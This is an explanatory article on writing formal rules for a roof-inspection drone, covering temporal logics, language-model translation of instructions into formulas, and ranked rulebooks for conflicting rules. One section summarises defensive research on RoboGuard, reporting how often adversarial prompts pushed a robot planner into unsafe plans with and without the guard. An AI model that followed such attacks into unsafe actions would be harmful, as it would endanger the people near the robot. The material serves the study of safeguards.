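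*Signal Convolution Logic* (Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues, 2018) works in continuous time and can require a statement to hold for at least a given share of an interval. The neighbour's rule becomes "outside the line for at least 90% of any ten minutes". The engineer can also give some parts of the interval more weight than others. The paper's example is blood sugar, which is more dangerous when it is high just before a meal. The logic has no "until", so it cannot express "not in the yard until permission". It can express the version of Rule A that allows the resident to withdraw permission, because that version uses only "always" and "or".

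### Following one person

Rule P depends only on the distance to the nearest person, so the number of people doesn't matter. But suppose another rule forbids following someone, defined as staying within 20 m of the same person for more than 30 s. On a busy street the nearest person changes every few seconds, yet somebody is always within 20 m. A drone that was only crossing a crowd would therefore violate a formula based on the distance to the nearest person, even though it followed no one.

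For three known people, an engineer can write the rule three times. For an unknown number, the formula needs a quantifier:

$$\forall p:\; G_{[0,H-30]}\,F_{[0,30]}\,(d_p > 20),$$

or "for every person $p$, the drone is always more than 20 m from $p$ at some point in the next 30 s". STL has no quantifiers over objects. First-order temporal logics do, and some stream languages, in which engineers define new streams of values from streams of sensor readings, have an equivalent.

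One of these is RTLola, which Schirmer uses to require that the drone reach each new waypoint within a time limit supplied with that waypoint. Whenever a waypoint appears, the monitor copies a template from the specification, gives the copy its own timer, and deletes the copy when the drone arrives. The anti-following rule would work the same way, with one timer per person.

Each copy of the timer takes up memory, and nobody knows before takeoff how many people will turn up. Schirmer therefore limits the number of active copies. If the limit is 20 and a school class comes out of a gate, the twenty-first child has no timer. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) used a version of the language for DLR's unmanned helicopters that left out templates for efficiency. A timer per person also requires the drone to keep track of who is who. If its tracking software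 loses the roofer behind the chimney and then assigns the same person a new number, the timer restarts from zero.

### Averages, rates and phases

A council might require that a drone's average noise at the nearest house stay below 50 dB over any minute. STL's temporal operators can't express this limit because they take minimums and maximums, not averages. "Always below 50 dB" would be violated by one loud second, even if the average for that minute were within the limit, and "eventually below 50 dB" would be satisfied by a minute with 59 loud seconds.

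RTLola has averages, sums, counts and integrals over sliding windows. One of Baumeister and colleagues' rules raises a warning when too many recent readings show fewer than nine GPS satellites. The same pattern fits the neighbour's window:

```
input window_distance: Float64
output near: UInt16 := Int(window_distance <= 15.0)
trigger @1Hz near.aggregate(over: 10min, using: Σ) > 60
  "Too long near the window"
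```

The second line produces a 1 for each reading inside the boundary and a 0 for each one outside. The third line adds up the last ten minutes of these values once a second and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 60. Because the code counts readings, the total is in seconds only if distance readings arrive once a second. At ten readings a second, the alarm would go off after six seconds inside the boundary.

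Some statistics are impractical to compute in flight. A monitor can compute an average by dividing the window into slices and keeping only a sum and a count for each. A median requires all the readings, which Schirmer warns may take unbounded memory. Schirmer therefore recommends that monitors in flight use only statistics they can compute from slice summaries, and leave the rest to the analysis of flight logs.

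Missions also have phases, which are clumsy to express in STL. Robot programmers often write a mission as a behavior tree, a diagram that arranges tasks in sequence, in parallel or as fallbacks for one another. Schirmer turns this into a specification language, *temporal behavior trees*, by putting an STL formula at each end point of the tree. In one example, a drone landing on a ship must move into position behind the deck, hold that position for a while, move above the touchdown point and then descend. A flight satisfies the sequence if its record can be cut into consecutive pieces so that each piece satisfies the formula for its phase. Other operators set a deadline for a phase, repeat it, or require at least $M$ of several subtrees to succeed together.

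These trees can express some rules that STL cannot. Schirmer's proof uses the rule that a statement must be true at every odd-numbered reading and may be true or false at the even ones. No single STL formula expresses this for flights of every length, but a tree can by repeating "true for one reading, then anything for one reading". A more practical benefit is that the trees help diagnose failures. For example, the best way of dividing a failed landing into segments might show that the drone reached its position but did not hold it.

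The time needed to find the best cut grows with the cube of the number of readings. A five-minute flight at ten readings a second produces 3,000 readings, and 3,000 cubed is 27 billion. The time also depends on the size of the tree. Schirmer offers faster approximations for flight logs but leaves monitoring in flight as an open problem. When the drone arrives behind the ship, a monitor cannot determine whether the first phase has ended, so in the worst case it has to keep track of every possible cut.

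### Places and groups of drones

Rules P and A conflicted when the roofer walked towards the drone and the only way out was over the yard. A rule to prevent this would require a clear way out at all times. STL cannot express that requirement because it concerns paths through space, and STL describes only how signals change over time.

STREL, the language Schirmer uses for the spatial class, adds a map in the form of a graph. The nodes are places or objects, and the links give the distances between them. The "somewhere" operator requires a suitable place within a given distance, such as a landing site within 1 km. The "escape" operator requires a path of a given length along which a condition holds at every point. The roof rule could then be "always escape, for at least 50 m, through places that are clear of people and outside the yard". Somebody has to build the graph and update it as people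 move.

Ten drones could watch the bedroom window for ten minutes by taking one-minute turns, with each drone obeying the 60 s limit. The engineer can catch this with a joint flight record by applying the limit to the distance between the window and the nearest drone. Rules about how the drones relate to one another are harder to express. For example, a rule might require each drone inspecting a roof to be in radio contact with at least one other that can see the landing area.

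*STL-GO*, short for spatio-temporal logic with graph operators, is a language for rules like this one. In *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026), each relation between drones has its own graph: which drone can sense which, which can communicate with which, and which has given another a task. The operators count how many of a drone's neighbours in a graph satisfy a condition. The paper contributes planners for search-and-rescue teams whose requirements are written in STL-GO. The planners assume that one computer plans for the whole team and that changes in the environment are known in advance. The second assumption would not hold near a roofer on a ladder, whose movements can't be known in advance.

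### Comparing possible flights

Every STL formula is evaluated on one flight at a time, so STL cannot express some reasonable rules about flights that the drone could have made but didn't.

Signal temporal logic cannot express the rule "It must always be possible to reach a landing site", because it is checked against a flight log, which shows where the drone went but not where else it could have gone. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the same example for a robot on a grid. Linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express that the robot can always get to a certain cell, but computation tree logic (CTL), which describes a branching tree of possible futures, can. However, CTL cannot express that the robot will eventually reach the cell and stay there, which LTL can.

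Privacy provides a harder case. Suppose an insurer wants four houses on a street inspected without letting passers-by learn which of them made a claim. A drone that flies straight to the damaged house breaks no rule that its own log could reveal. The leak lies in the comparison, because a different claim would have produced a visibly different flight. Researchers call a requirement on a whole set of flights a *hyperproperty*, and logics such as HyperLTL express it by putting quantifiers over flights in front of the formula. With $h_\pi$ for the house that flight $\pi$ inspects and $o_\pi$ for what a passer-by can see of it, the rule is

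$$\forall \pi\; \exists \pi':\; (h_\pi \ne h_{\pi'}) \;\land\; G\,(o_\pi = o_{\pi'}).$$

The formula requires that for every possible flight, another possible flight inspects a different house and looks the same from the street. A drone that hovers at all four houses for equal times, in a fixed order, and secretly records only one would satisfy it. The formula is still fairly weak, since a passer-by could narrow the choice to two houses, or guess correctly because the other flight rarely happens.

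No monitor can confirm the rule from the log of one flight, because the matching flight $\pi'$ may never take place, so an engineer has to analyse the planner instead. The quantifiers also make HyperLTL awkward for teams. When Paul and colleagues rewrote their team rules in HyperLTL, treating each drone as a separate execution, the formulas either grew in proportion to the team's size or needed alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers.

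### Purpose and vague words

A formula in STL, or in any of the richer languages, gives the same verdict on two flights whose signals are identical, even if the operators have different purposes. Suppose two drones fly the same path past a bedroom window at the same speed, one to photograph the gutter above it and the other so that its operator can look in. No formula over their position signals can tell these flights apart. Signals for the camera's direction and zoom would distinguish some such pairs, but they would not distinguish an operator who captures the bedroom by accident from one who meant to.

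Words such as "loitering", "harassing" and "suspicious" pose the same problem because no sensor measures what they describe. Written law contains many such words. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project to formalise German overtaking rules, one of which says that a driver changing lanes must not "endanger" anyone behind. The project's researchers first had to decide what "endangered" meant, a step they called *concretisation*. Another team formalised three passages from Britain's Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words. Sogokon and colleagues think that requirements about what a pilot of a certain skill could manage cannot yet be formalised.

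A precise rule can also fail to serve the purpose of the standard it replaces. The driver-assistance company Mobileye replaced the duty of "reasonable care" with five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, and defined the safe distances mathematically. Critics replied that a car following these rules would not be to blame for an accident but could still have one.

Rule L is a concrete version of "don't hang about by the neighbour's window". A drone with a long lens can hover 16 m away all afternoon without violating it, but a drone violates it if a gust pins it at 14 m for 35 s. The rule's distance and time limits reflect somebody's judgement of what the neighbour would tolerate, and a different neighbour might choose other limits.

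### Computing the missing quantity elsewhere

Engineers usually answer these objections by pointing out that STL does not restrict where its signals come from. If another program computes $c(t)$, the number of seconds spent near the window in the last ten minutes, the neighbour's rule shrinks to

$$G_{[0,H]}\,(60 - c \ge 0).$$

Separate programs can also supply the average noise, the longest time spent near any one person, or the length of the clearest escape route. Rule P already depends on such a program to find the nearest person.

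But the difficult part of the rule is now in that program, and a proof about the formula assumes that $c$ is correct. The robustness is also now in seconds, so 40 s at 2 m from the glass scores the same as 40 s at 14 m.

Schirmer uses an example to show how easily the outside program can go wrong. After a command to climb, a drone's altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within one second. The formula takes one line in a discrete-time relative of LTL, but other code has to determine whether its statement "altitude increased" is true. The RTLola version takes three lines and includes that computation. A handwritten version in pseudocode takes about 40 lines and runs a separate timer.

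Schirmer includes the handwritten version to show how hard such code is to read, but the code also has a bug. With each new reading, the program overwrites its record of whether the drone has climbed, and the timer checks that record only when the second is up. A drone that obeys the rule by climbing, then levels off after half a second, therefore triggers a violation message.

Schirmer also describes a safer arrangement, which is to compute the quantity in a stream language and apply the logic to the result. Software can then check the computation for type errors and calculate how much memory it needs before takeoff, as Baumeister and colleagues did for DLR's helicopters. This works for sums and timers, but it does not help with a neural network that rates how "suspicious" a flight looks from 0 to 1. An engineer can write an STL rule that requires the score to stay below 0.8, but the rule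 still does not define precisely what makes a flight suspicious.

### Decidability and readability

Checking a recorded flight against a formula is feasible in most of these languages. Determining before takeoff whether any flight could satisfy a whole set of rules is much harder. *Making Metric Temporal Logic Rational* (2017) notes that for MTL this problem is undecidable in continuous time. If formulas are evaluated only at timestamped events, an algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

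For sampled signals, the classic technique splits a formula into what must hold now and what must hold at the next step, and so builds a finite diagram of all the ways to satisfy it. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (Yu, Lee and Bae, 2026) gives the first such method for STL in continuous time. Because continuous time has no next step, the method moves from one interval to the next, and every part of the formula stays true or stays false throughout each interval. To make the problem manageable, it requires that the flight be finite, that truth values change only finitely often, and that no time limit be a single instant, such as "exactly 30 s later". The diagram can still grow exponentially with the length of the formula and the fineness of its time limits.

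More expressive languages usually need further restrictions. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* mentions a decidable variant of Duration Calculus that has no negation, which is a serious limitation in a language for writing prohibitions.

Formulas should also be readable, so that the householder or a safety officer can check that they match the rules. Chen and colleagues chose a plain "at least this much time" operator partly because Silvetti and colleagues' logic requires users to understand convolution, a technique from signal processing. Schirmer writes that engineers seldom learn any specification language as students, that most of the tools are academic, and that no language covers all four classes. The roof drone would need at least two languages, STL for permission and deadlines, and a stream language for the time near the window and the timer on each passer-by.

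## Translating plain-language instructions into formal rules

A householder who wants a roof inspected will describe the job in plain language, which must then be translated into a formula in Signal Temporal Logic (STL). Researchers now mostly use language models for this, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). The models get between about 2% and more than 80% of formulas wrong, depending largely on what the test sentences leave out.

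### From a sentence to a formula

Take the second half of the owner's request, "don't hang about by the neighbour's window". A translator has four things to do:

1. Find the predicates. "By the window" is about distance, so the signal is the distance to the window and the predicate is "more than 15 m".
2. Extract the time bounds. "Hang about" has to become a number of seconds, here 30.
3. Choose the operators. The right pattern is "always eventually" outside the line, not a plain "always".
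4. Link names to places. "The neighbour's window" has to become a particular point on the drone's map.

The sentence includes neither 15 nor 30, so the translator must use default values, ask for the numbers, or make them up. "Finish within five minutes" is easier to translate because it includes the time limit.

The fourth step is harder than it might seem. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested general-purpose models on requirements that came with a list of permitted names. The models' main failure was writing well-formed LTL with names that didn't match the list or that they had invented. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o produced a formula with the right meaning 14.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the paper's own system. A program can easily catch invented names by rejecting any that aren't on the map, but that check would miss a formula that confuses one of the neighbour's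 windows with another.

### A small model trained for the job

Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe the most complete drone system of this kind in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation*. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They took 20,000 pairs of sentences and STL formulas from an existing dataset for training and held out another 4,000 for testing.

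The pairs contain the correct formulas but not the steps for deriving them, so Ping and colleagues gave a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, each sentence with its formula and had it write out those steps, from identifying the predicates, time bounds and operators to assembling the formula. They trained the small model to reproduce this reasoning and then the formula. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the small model wrote several answers to the same sentence, a program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

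The score rewarded reasoning that was correctly formatted and long enough, valid STL syntax, and resemblance to the correct formula. It measured resemblance with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation. BLEU is a crude measure here because a long formula with one "always" wrongly replaced by "eventually" still overlaps almost completely with the correct one.

In the final, stricter test, a formula counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after a program had standardised the notation. The trained model scored 98.0%, compared with 45.2% for the same model with a prompt but no training. A fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 94.8%.

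It is less clear how much the reasoning traces contributed. The paper's text reports a gain of 5.8 percentage points over training without them, but its table gives 93.3% for the model trained without traces, which makes the gain 4.7 points. The better model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so even the 4.7 points are not due to the traces alone.

An accuracy of 98.0% means that about 80 of the 4,000 formulas were wrong. The test sentences also came from the same dataset as the training sentences, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on instructions a householder might type. In the flight examples, the instructions already contained symbols for the regions, so the person giving them had already done the fourth step.

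Even with that help, the published examples lose some meaning. One instruction asks the drone to reach a goal and to visit one of two intermediate targets "along the way". The system's formula requires a visit to a target at some time and a visit to the goal at some time, so a drone that flew to the goal first and the target afterwards would satisfy it. With $R_g$ for "at the goal" and $R_{t1}$ and $R_{t2}$ for "at a target", one more condition would restore the order:

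$$(\neg R_g)\;U_{[0,T]}\;(R_{t1} \lor R_{t2}).$$

The planned flight happened to visit a target first, so nothing went wrong in the simulation.

### Turning the formula into a flight plan

Ping and colleagues then convert the formula into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns, such as the drone's position and acceleration, can take any value within limits, and others can only be 0 or 1. They divide the flight into steps of one second. For each part of the formula and each step $k$, they add a binary variable $z_k$ that can be 1 only if that part holds at that step. If the part is a predicate $\mu(x_k) \ge 0$, the constraints are

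$$\mu(x_k) + (1 - z_k)M \ge \gamma, \qquad \mu(x_k) - z_k M \le \gamma,$$

where $M$ is a very large constant and $\gamma$ is a margin that cannot be negative. When $z_k = 1$, the first constraint requires the predicate to hold with at least the margin $\gamma$. When $z_k = 0$, the large constant makes that constraint true whatever the drone does. The solver looks for a flight with a large margin and little control effort.

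The connectives become simple inequalities. The variable for an "and" can be 1 only if the variables for all its parts are 1, and the variable for an "or" can be 1 only if at least one of them is. Because "always" is an "and" over time steps and "eventually" an "or", rule L would turn into one short inequality for each step:

$$z_k + z_{k+1} + \dots + z_{k+30} \ge 1,$$

where $z_k$ can be 1 only if the drone is more than 15 m from the window at step $k$. In any 31 consecutive steps, the drone must be outside the line at least once. A last constraint sets the variable for the whole formula to 1, so every solution is a flight that satisfies the formula at the steps.

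This method has three restrictions. The predicates must be linear, so an engineer has to replace the 15 m circle around the window with a polygon. The planner needs to know the surroundings in advance, so it cannot account for a roofer who moves around. It checks the formula only once a second, and the simulated drone could fly 5 m in that time, so obstacles need the usual margin to cover movement between checks.

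### Repairing an impossible instruction

Sometimes no flight satisfies the formula. In one simulation, the instruction was to reach a goal within 20 s while avoiding an obstacle directly between the drone and the goal. Even at top speed, the drone needed more than 20 s to fly around the obstacle.

A solver can find a small set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped. Ping and colleagues label each constraint with the part of the formula it came from, so their program could trace the conflict to the deadline. The program then gave a language model the original sentence, the formula and the conflict, and prompted it to choose between relaxing the time limit and relaxing the place condition. The model chose the time limit, and the solver calculated the extension by penalizing each second of delay. The repaired formula allowed 30 s and left the obstacle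 and the goal region unchanged.

The language model never gets to relax an obstacle or a no-fly zone, because the program leaves them out of its choices. This is a sensible protection, but it depends on somebody having marked the right rules as safety rules. Obstacles and no-fly zones are obvious cases. The limit on time near the window looks much like an ordinary task deadline, and a system that filed it as one could solve a scheduling problem by letting the drone hover there for longer. The method also does not include asking the person who gave the order. If the 20 s came from a battery warning, 30 s is the wrong repair. (A priority order written beforehand is a more general way to decide which rule gives way.)

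Ping and colleagues report one outdoor mission, with a DJI Matrice 300 quadrotor. The instruction was to search three rescue areas within 60 s and avoid all no-fly zones. A computer on the ground translated the instruction, planned the flight and sent the result to the drone by radio. The drone visited all three areas in time, stayed out of the five no-fly zones and detected a person waiting for rescue in the first area. A single success on a mapped site shows that the parts work together, but not how often they fail. The formula also reduced "search" to entering each area at least once, so a drone that only crossed a corner of each area would have met that requirement.

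### Safety rules that a model writes from a map

Ping and colleagues' translator translates whatever the user writes, so it has no defence against a user who asks for something harmful. RoboGuard, a guard for ground robots by Ravichandran and colleagues, avoids this weakness because its formulas come from the designers' rules and the robot's map. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

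For a map with a person, a drill and a doorway, the rule-writing model produced three LTL formulas. They require that the robot never go to the person, never inspect the drill, and eventually leave the doorway if it goes there. Because the model relies on the map, it can't write a formula about a person who is not yet on the map.

A conventional program joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The rule "never go to the person" needs only two states, "not broken" and "broken", and going to the person moves the automaton permanently into the second. The program feeds the proposed plan into the automaton one action at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, which in this example is "not broken", the plan goes ahead.

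Ravichandran and colleagues tested the guard in simulation with 70 prompts that asked for harmful acts, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of surroundings. With adversarial versions of these prompts, the robot's planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials. The guard reduced this to 2.3%, or about five in 210. In the strongest test, where the attacker could see the guard's internal state as well as the map, the figure rose to 5.2%. The guard did not block any of the harmless tasks. On the real robot, none of the 35 harmful requests succeeded.

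In another experiment, Ravichandran and colleagues removed the sentence or two of reasoning that the model ordinarily writes before each formula. Failures rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random. With the reasoning in place, the same extra randomness made no difference. In an illustrated case without reasoning, the model left out the person and banned the doorway outright. The researchers attribute the extra failures to worse formulas, because the automaton check was the same throughout.

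### Harder sentences and calibrated doubt

Requirements from engineering practice often contain units and arithmetic. An altitude in feet and a time limit of "half an hour" have to be converted to metres and seconds before they fit into a formula. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model four small calculators, for durations, unit conversion, arithmetic and the time between two clock readings. The model decides what to calculate and builds the formula from the results. For "10,000 ft", for example, the unit converter returns 3,048 m, which the model puts in the predicate.

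They also built a test set of 28,880 sentences in English and Chinese, in which 73% need at least one such calculation. The signals are real quantities from fields such as aviation and robotics. Their trained model has four billion parameters, and they compared it with much larger commercial ones:

| Correct formulas | ReasonSTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English test set, automatic match | 51% | 26% | 31% |
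| English test set, 100 cases judged by people | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| About 200 sentences written by hand | 54% | 53% | 51% |

Under human judgement, shown in the second row, all three translators were right about half the time. The small model scored twice as high as Claude in the first row mostly because the automatic matching rejected formulas that had the right meaning but a different form. On an older and simpler test set without calculations, a version of Ye and colleagues' model scored 81%. Newer models may well do better than any of these, but the spread from 51% to 98% is due more to differences between the sentences than between the translators. A drone maker would have to measure accuracy on its own customers' requests.

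None of these systems indicates when its translation is uncertain. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an LTL formula one symbol at a time and requests help at doubtful steps. At each step, it gives a language model the same question ten times. If eight of the ten replies are "eventually" and two are "always", the frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2.

Those frequencies are not reliable probabilities, since a model can repeat a mistake ten times. So Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrate them on 200 sentences with known correct formulas. For each sentence, they record the lowest frequency that either of two models gave to the correct symbol at any step. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of those 200 values. For a new sentence, the program keeps every reply that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the program adds it to the formula. If several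 remain, it consults the second model and keeps the replies the two have in common. If that still leaves more than one, it asks the user. This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees that at least 95% of new formulas will be correct on average.

In tests with delivery tasks for a ground robot, 99.24% of the formulas were correct when the target was 99%. The user had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second model.

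The guarantee holds only if the new sentences come from the same source as the calibration sentences and the user picks the right option when asked. It is also an average, so an unusual request may be much more likely to be mistranslated than a routine one. With a 99% guarantee, an owner who gives five instructions a day should still expect about one wrong formula every three weeks.

Whether a translation counts as correct also depends on how whoever prepared the calibration set interpreted the instruction. One test instruction tells the robot to avoid a region "until you reach street 4 while delivering pass 4" from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may make the delivery at any time or only after it reaches the street, and the two readings produce formulas that are not equivalent. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading because that was what they had meant, and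 they acknowledge that a user who reads such sentences differently could weaken the guarantee.

### A wrong formula is enforced just as faithfully

The central objection to the whole approach is that planners, monitors and guards work from the formula and have no access to what the owner meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that translation into formal structures itself introduces errors of meaning. Suppose a translator gets rule L almost right but swaps the two operators:

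$$F_{[0,H-30]}\,G_{[0,30]}\,(d_W - 15 > 0).$$

This formula requires the drone to spend 30 s away from the window at some point in the flight. Almost any flight satisfies it, including one with a 60 s hover 9 m from the glass. The planner would approve the hover, and the monitor would report that the rule holds. The robustness could be large, because it measures how strongly the flight satisfies the formula as written.

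A system can provably follow its formal rules, or score perfectly against them, even if the rules misstate the original instructions. RoboGuard's guarantee covers only the formulas as written. In explaining its doorway rule, the model wrote that the robot must leave "immediately", but the formula only requires it to leave eventually. *Soteria* (2026), a system for software agents that call tools, reports no violations of its specifications with any model tested, but people still had to validate those specifications by hand.

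Mistakes that make a rule too strict are usually easy to notice. If the translator forbids the drone from ever coming within 15 m of the window, the inspection fails and the owner complains. If the rule is too loose, the inspection still succeeds, and the owner may not learn of the mistake until the neighbour complains.

Translated rules can be useful even when they are imperfect. RoboGuard's formulas had flaws but still stopped nearly all the unsafe plans, partly because the model that wrote them worked separately from the planner and was never given the harmful request. An unsafe plan got through only if the formulas also failed to rule it out. This protection is weaker when the plan and the formula come from the same sentence, because one misreading can make both wrong. Another advantage of a formula is that someone can inspect it before takeoff, correct it and reuse it, which is hard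 to do with a planner that may respond differently to the same request each time.

### Ways to catch a bad translation

The most direct way to catch translation errors is to have an expert read every formula. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) does this for block-stacking and route-planning tasks. If the expert rejects a formula, the language model writes another. Once the expert approves one, a program checks each plan against it and returns any failed plan to the model, with a plain-English description of the step that failed and the rule it broke. The model may run out of attempts and produce no plan, but the program won't accept a plan that breaks the approved formula. One review covers every later run with the same task and rules, so this method suits a delivery company with a fixed route better than a householder who makes new requests while the drone is in the air.

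Most owners can't read a formula, so a program could paraphrase it back to them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula came from, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The risk is that a model that misread the sentence will give an explanation that doesn't match the formula it wrote. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) makes a related criticism of translators that rely on a single model, because nothing outside the model checks its blind spots. A fixed program that puts the operators into words avoids this problem, but few owners would recognise its literal reading of rule L as a ban on lingering.

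Example flights may be easier to judge. A resident shown a map of a flight that kept out of the yard because permission never came would accept it at once, which would expose the fault in the first "until" formula for rule A. If a translator offers two candidate formulas, a planner like Ping and colleagues' can search for a flight that satisfies one and violates the other, which is the most useful flight to ask about. Researchers also use examples in place of sentences, as in the methods Tumova and colleagues cite that learn formulas from demonstrations of good and sometimes bad behaviour. But a dozen flights can't test every situation, and if no example includes a gust of wind or a second person, the examples won't show how the formula applies in those situations.

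Fixed templates leave less room for error. An engineer writes and tests "never stay within ___ m of ___ for more than ___ s" once, and the translator only has to choose the template and fill in the blanks. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* describes some earlier translators that sorted each sentence into a known pattern and then filled in its arguments, and a 2026 system pairs such a classifier with a language model. The template fixes the order of the operators, which would prevent the swap in rule L. The translator could still enter a wrong number or the wrong window, but an owner can check "15 m, bedroom window, 30 s" at a glance. The translator has to refuse a request that fits no template or pass it to a less reliable method.

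For rules that protect other people, the strongest of these remedies is to have a person write the formulas for those rules (P, L and A), test them on example flights and lock them before the drone is sold or set up. The language model translates only the task, such as which gutter to photograph. A mistranslated task wastes a flight, but it can't reduce the required distance from the roofer. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) applies a similar division to the formulas a model generates, requiring them to comply with externally imposed safety restrictions.

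Rules written in advance are less flexible. RoboGuard used a language model because nobody can list in advance every object that might be dangerous in every building, and a locked rule about people and windows doesn't cover a loose power cable. Advance rules can also be wrong, as rule A was with its faulty "until", and then every drone that carries them has the same fault. But there are few enough of them that an engineer can spend a week on each.

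## Ranking conflicting rules with rulebooks

Four correct formulas can still leave the drone with no flight that obeys them all. Suppose the roof inspection has run long and the autopilot reports a low battery. The drone is near the neighbour's window, and a roofer is standing on the direct route to the landing spot. A longer route would avoid both the roofer and the yard, but the battery won't last that far. Three flights remain:

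- Flight A cuts across the yard without permission, which takes 5 s, and lands 20 s late.
- Flight B goes straight past the roofer at a distance of 6 m and lands on time.
- Flight C waits by the window until the roofer moves on. It overruns the 30 s limit by 40 s and lands 60 s late.

If the engineer joins the rules with "and", all three flights violate the specification. A program then needs a way to identify the least bad violation, and a rulebook provides one.

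### The order on rules and the order on flights

Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a priority order. Each rule $r$ gives every possible flight $x$ a *violation score* $r(x)$, which is zero if the flight obeys the rule and larger the worse the violation. The priority order is a *pre-order*, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if rule $a$ ranks at least as high as rule $b$, and $b$ at least as high as rule $c$, then $a$ ranks at least as high as $c$. Two rules can therefore have different ranks, the same rank, or no ranking against each other.

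The order on rules produces an order on flights. Flight $x$ is at least as good as flight $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse on a rule, it does strictly better on some higher-priority rule:

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Flight $x$ is strictly better than $y$ if, in addition, $y$ is not at least as good as $x$. Censi and colleagues prove that the order on flights is itself a pre-order, so one flight can never be strictly better than a second, the second strictly better than a third, and the third strictly better than the first.

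In the roof drone example, the rule about people (P) ranks highest and the rule about lateness (T) ranks lowest. The rules about garden entry (G, called A earlier) and loitering (L) fall between them. The rulebook does not rank G and L against each other.

| Flight | P: metres inside the 10 m limit | G: seconds in the yard | L: seconds over the 30 s limit | T: seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
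| A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Flight A beats B because it scores better on P, which ranks above G and T, the two rules on which A does worse. B does not score better than A on any rule ranked above P, so nothing makes up for its worse score on P. Likewise, flight C beats B because its better score on P outweighs its worse scores on L and T.

Flights A and C cannot be compared. A does worse on G, and C does worse on L. Only a better score on a higher-ranked rule could make up for either, but P is the only rule above G or L, and the flights tie on P. A lands 40 s sooner, but landing time is the lowest rule, so it can't make up for A's worse score on G.

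So the rulebook rules out the flight past the roofer and leaves a choice between A and C. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage when nobody minds which flight the planner chooses. Anyone who does mind can rank one rule above the other. If G ranks above L, the planner selects C because it scores better on G, despite the longer stay by the window, and if L ranks above G, the planner selects A.

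Giving G and L the same rank would not decide between A and C, because the definition requires a strictly higher rule. The engineer would also have to combine the two rules into one score, for example by adding the seconds of violation. If all seconds count equally, A wins with the lower score, 5 against 40. If a second in the yard counts as much as ten by the window, C wins with 40 against 50.

Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit never reverse an existing strict preference in a rulebook: adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank in this way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let each manufacturer complete it. Adding a rule anywhere else is riskier. For instance, a noise rule placed above P could reverse the earlier preference and send the drone past the roofer.

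### Choosing the violation scores

Most specifications are mainly concerned with whether a flight obeys a rule, but an engineer writing a rulebook also has to decide what the drone should do when it is going to break a rule anyway. Censi and colleagues use a 45 km/h speed limit as an example. If the score is 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly doesn't improve its score by slowing down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it can't avoid a crash.

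STL robustness can supply a score, but it may be in the wrong units. For rule L, robustness is the distance in metres from the 15 m line, whereas the table uses extra seconds spent by the window.

Robustness also depends only on the worst moment, so a planner can't use it to choose a brief violation over a long one of the same depth. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe two ways for a car to pass a broken-down vehicle. Both leave the lane by the same distance and get the same robustness score, but only one returns to it. Their replacement score adds the depth of a violation to the time it will continue, with an adjustable weight on the time. In one simulated scene, a planner with a purely time-based score drove the car off the road to let an ambulance pass and never returned to the lane. With the combined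 score, the car returned quickly.

For rules about people, the engineer must also decide how to combine scores across people, because one flight can pass several. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) score each moment for each person, combine each person's scores over time, and then combine the results across people. If the engineer takes the maximum across people, passing ten people at 6 m is no worse than passing one at that distance. With a sum, the planner may pass one person very closely to avoid passing ten at 9 m.

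### How planners use the order

When the ranking is complete, a program can compare flights in *lexicographic* order, the way a dictionary orders words. It compares them on the highest rule and goes on to the next only if they tie. With the ranking P, G, L, T, flight C comes before A, and A before B. *Minimum-violation planning* searches for the flight that comes first in such an order. The search always has an answer, even when no flight satisfies all the rules and a shield therefore could not enforce them.

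The usual method finds the lowest possible score on P, then the lowest score on G among the flights that achieve it, and so on down the list. This requires a separate optimisation for each rule, each with one more constraint than the last.

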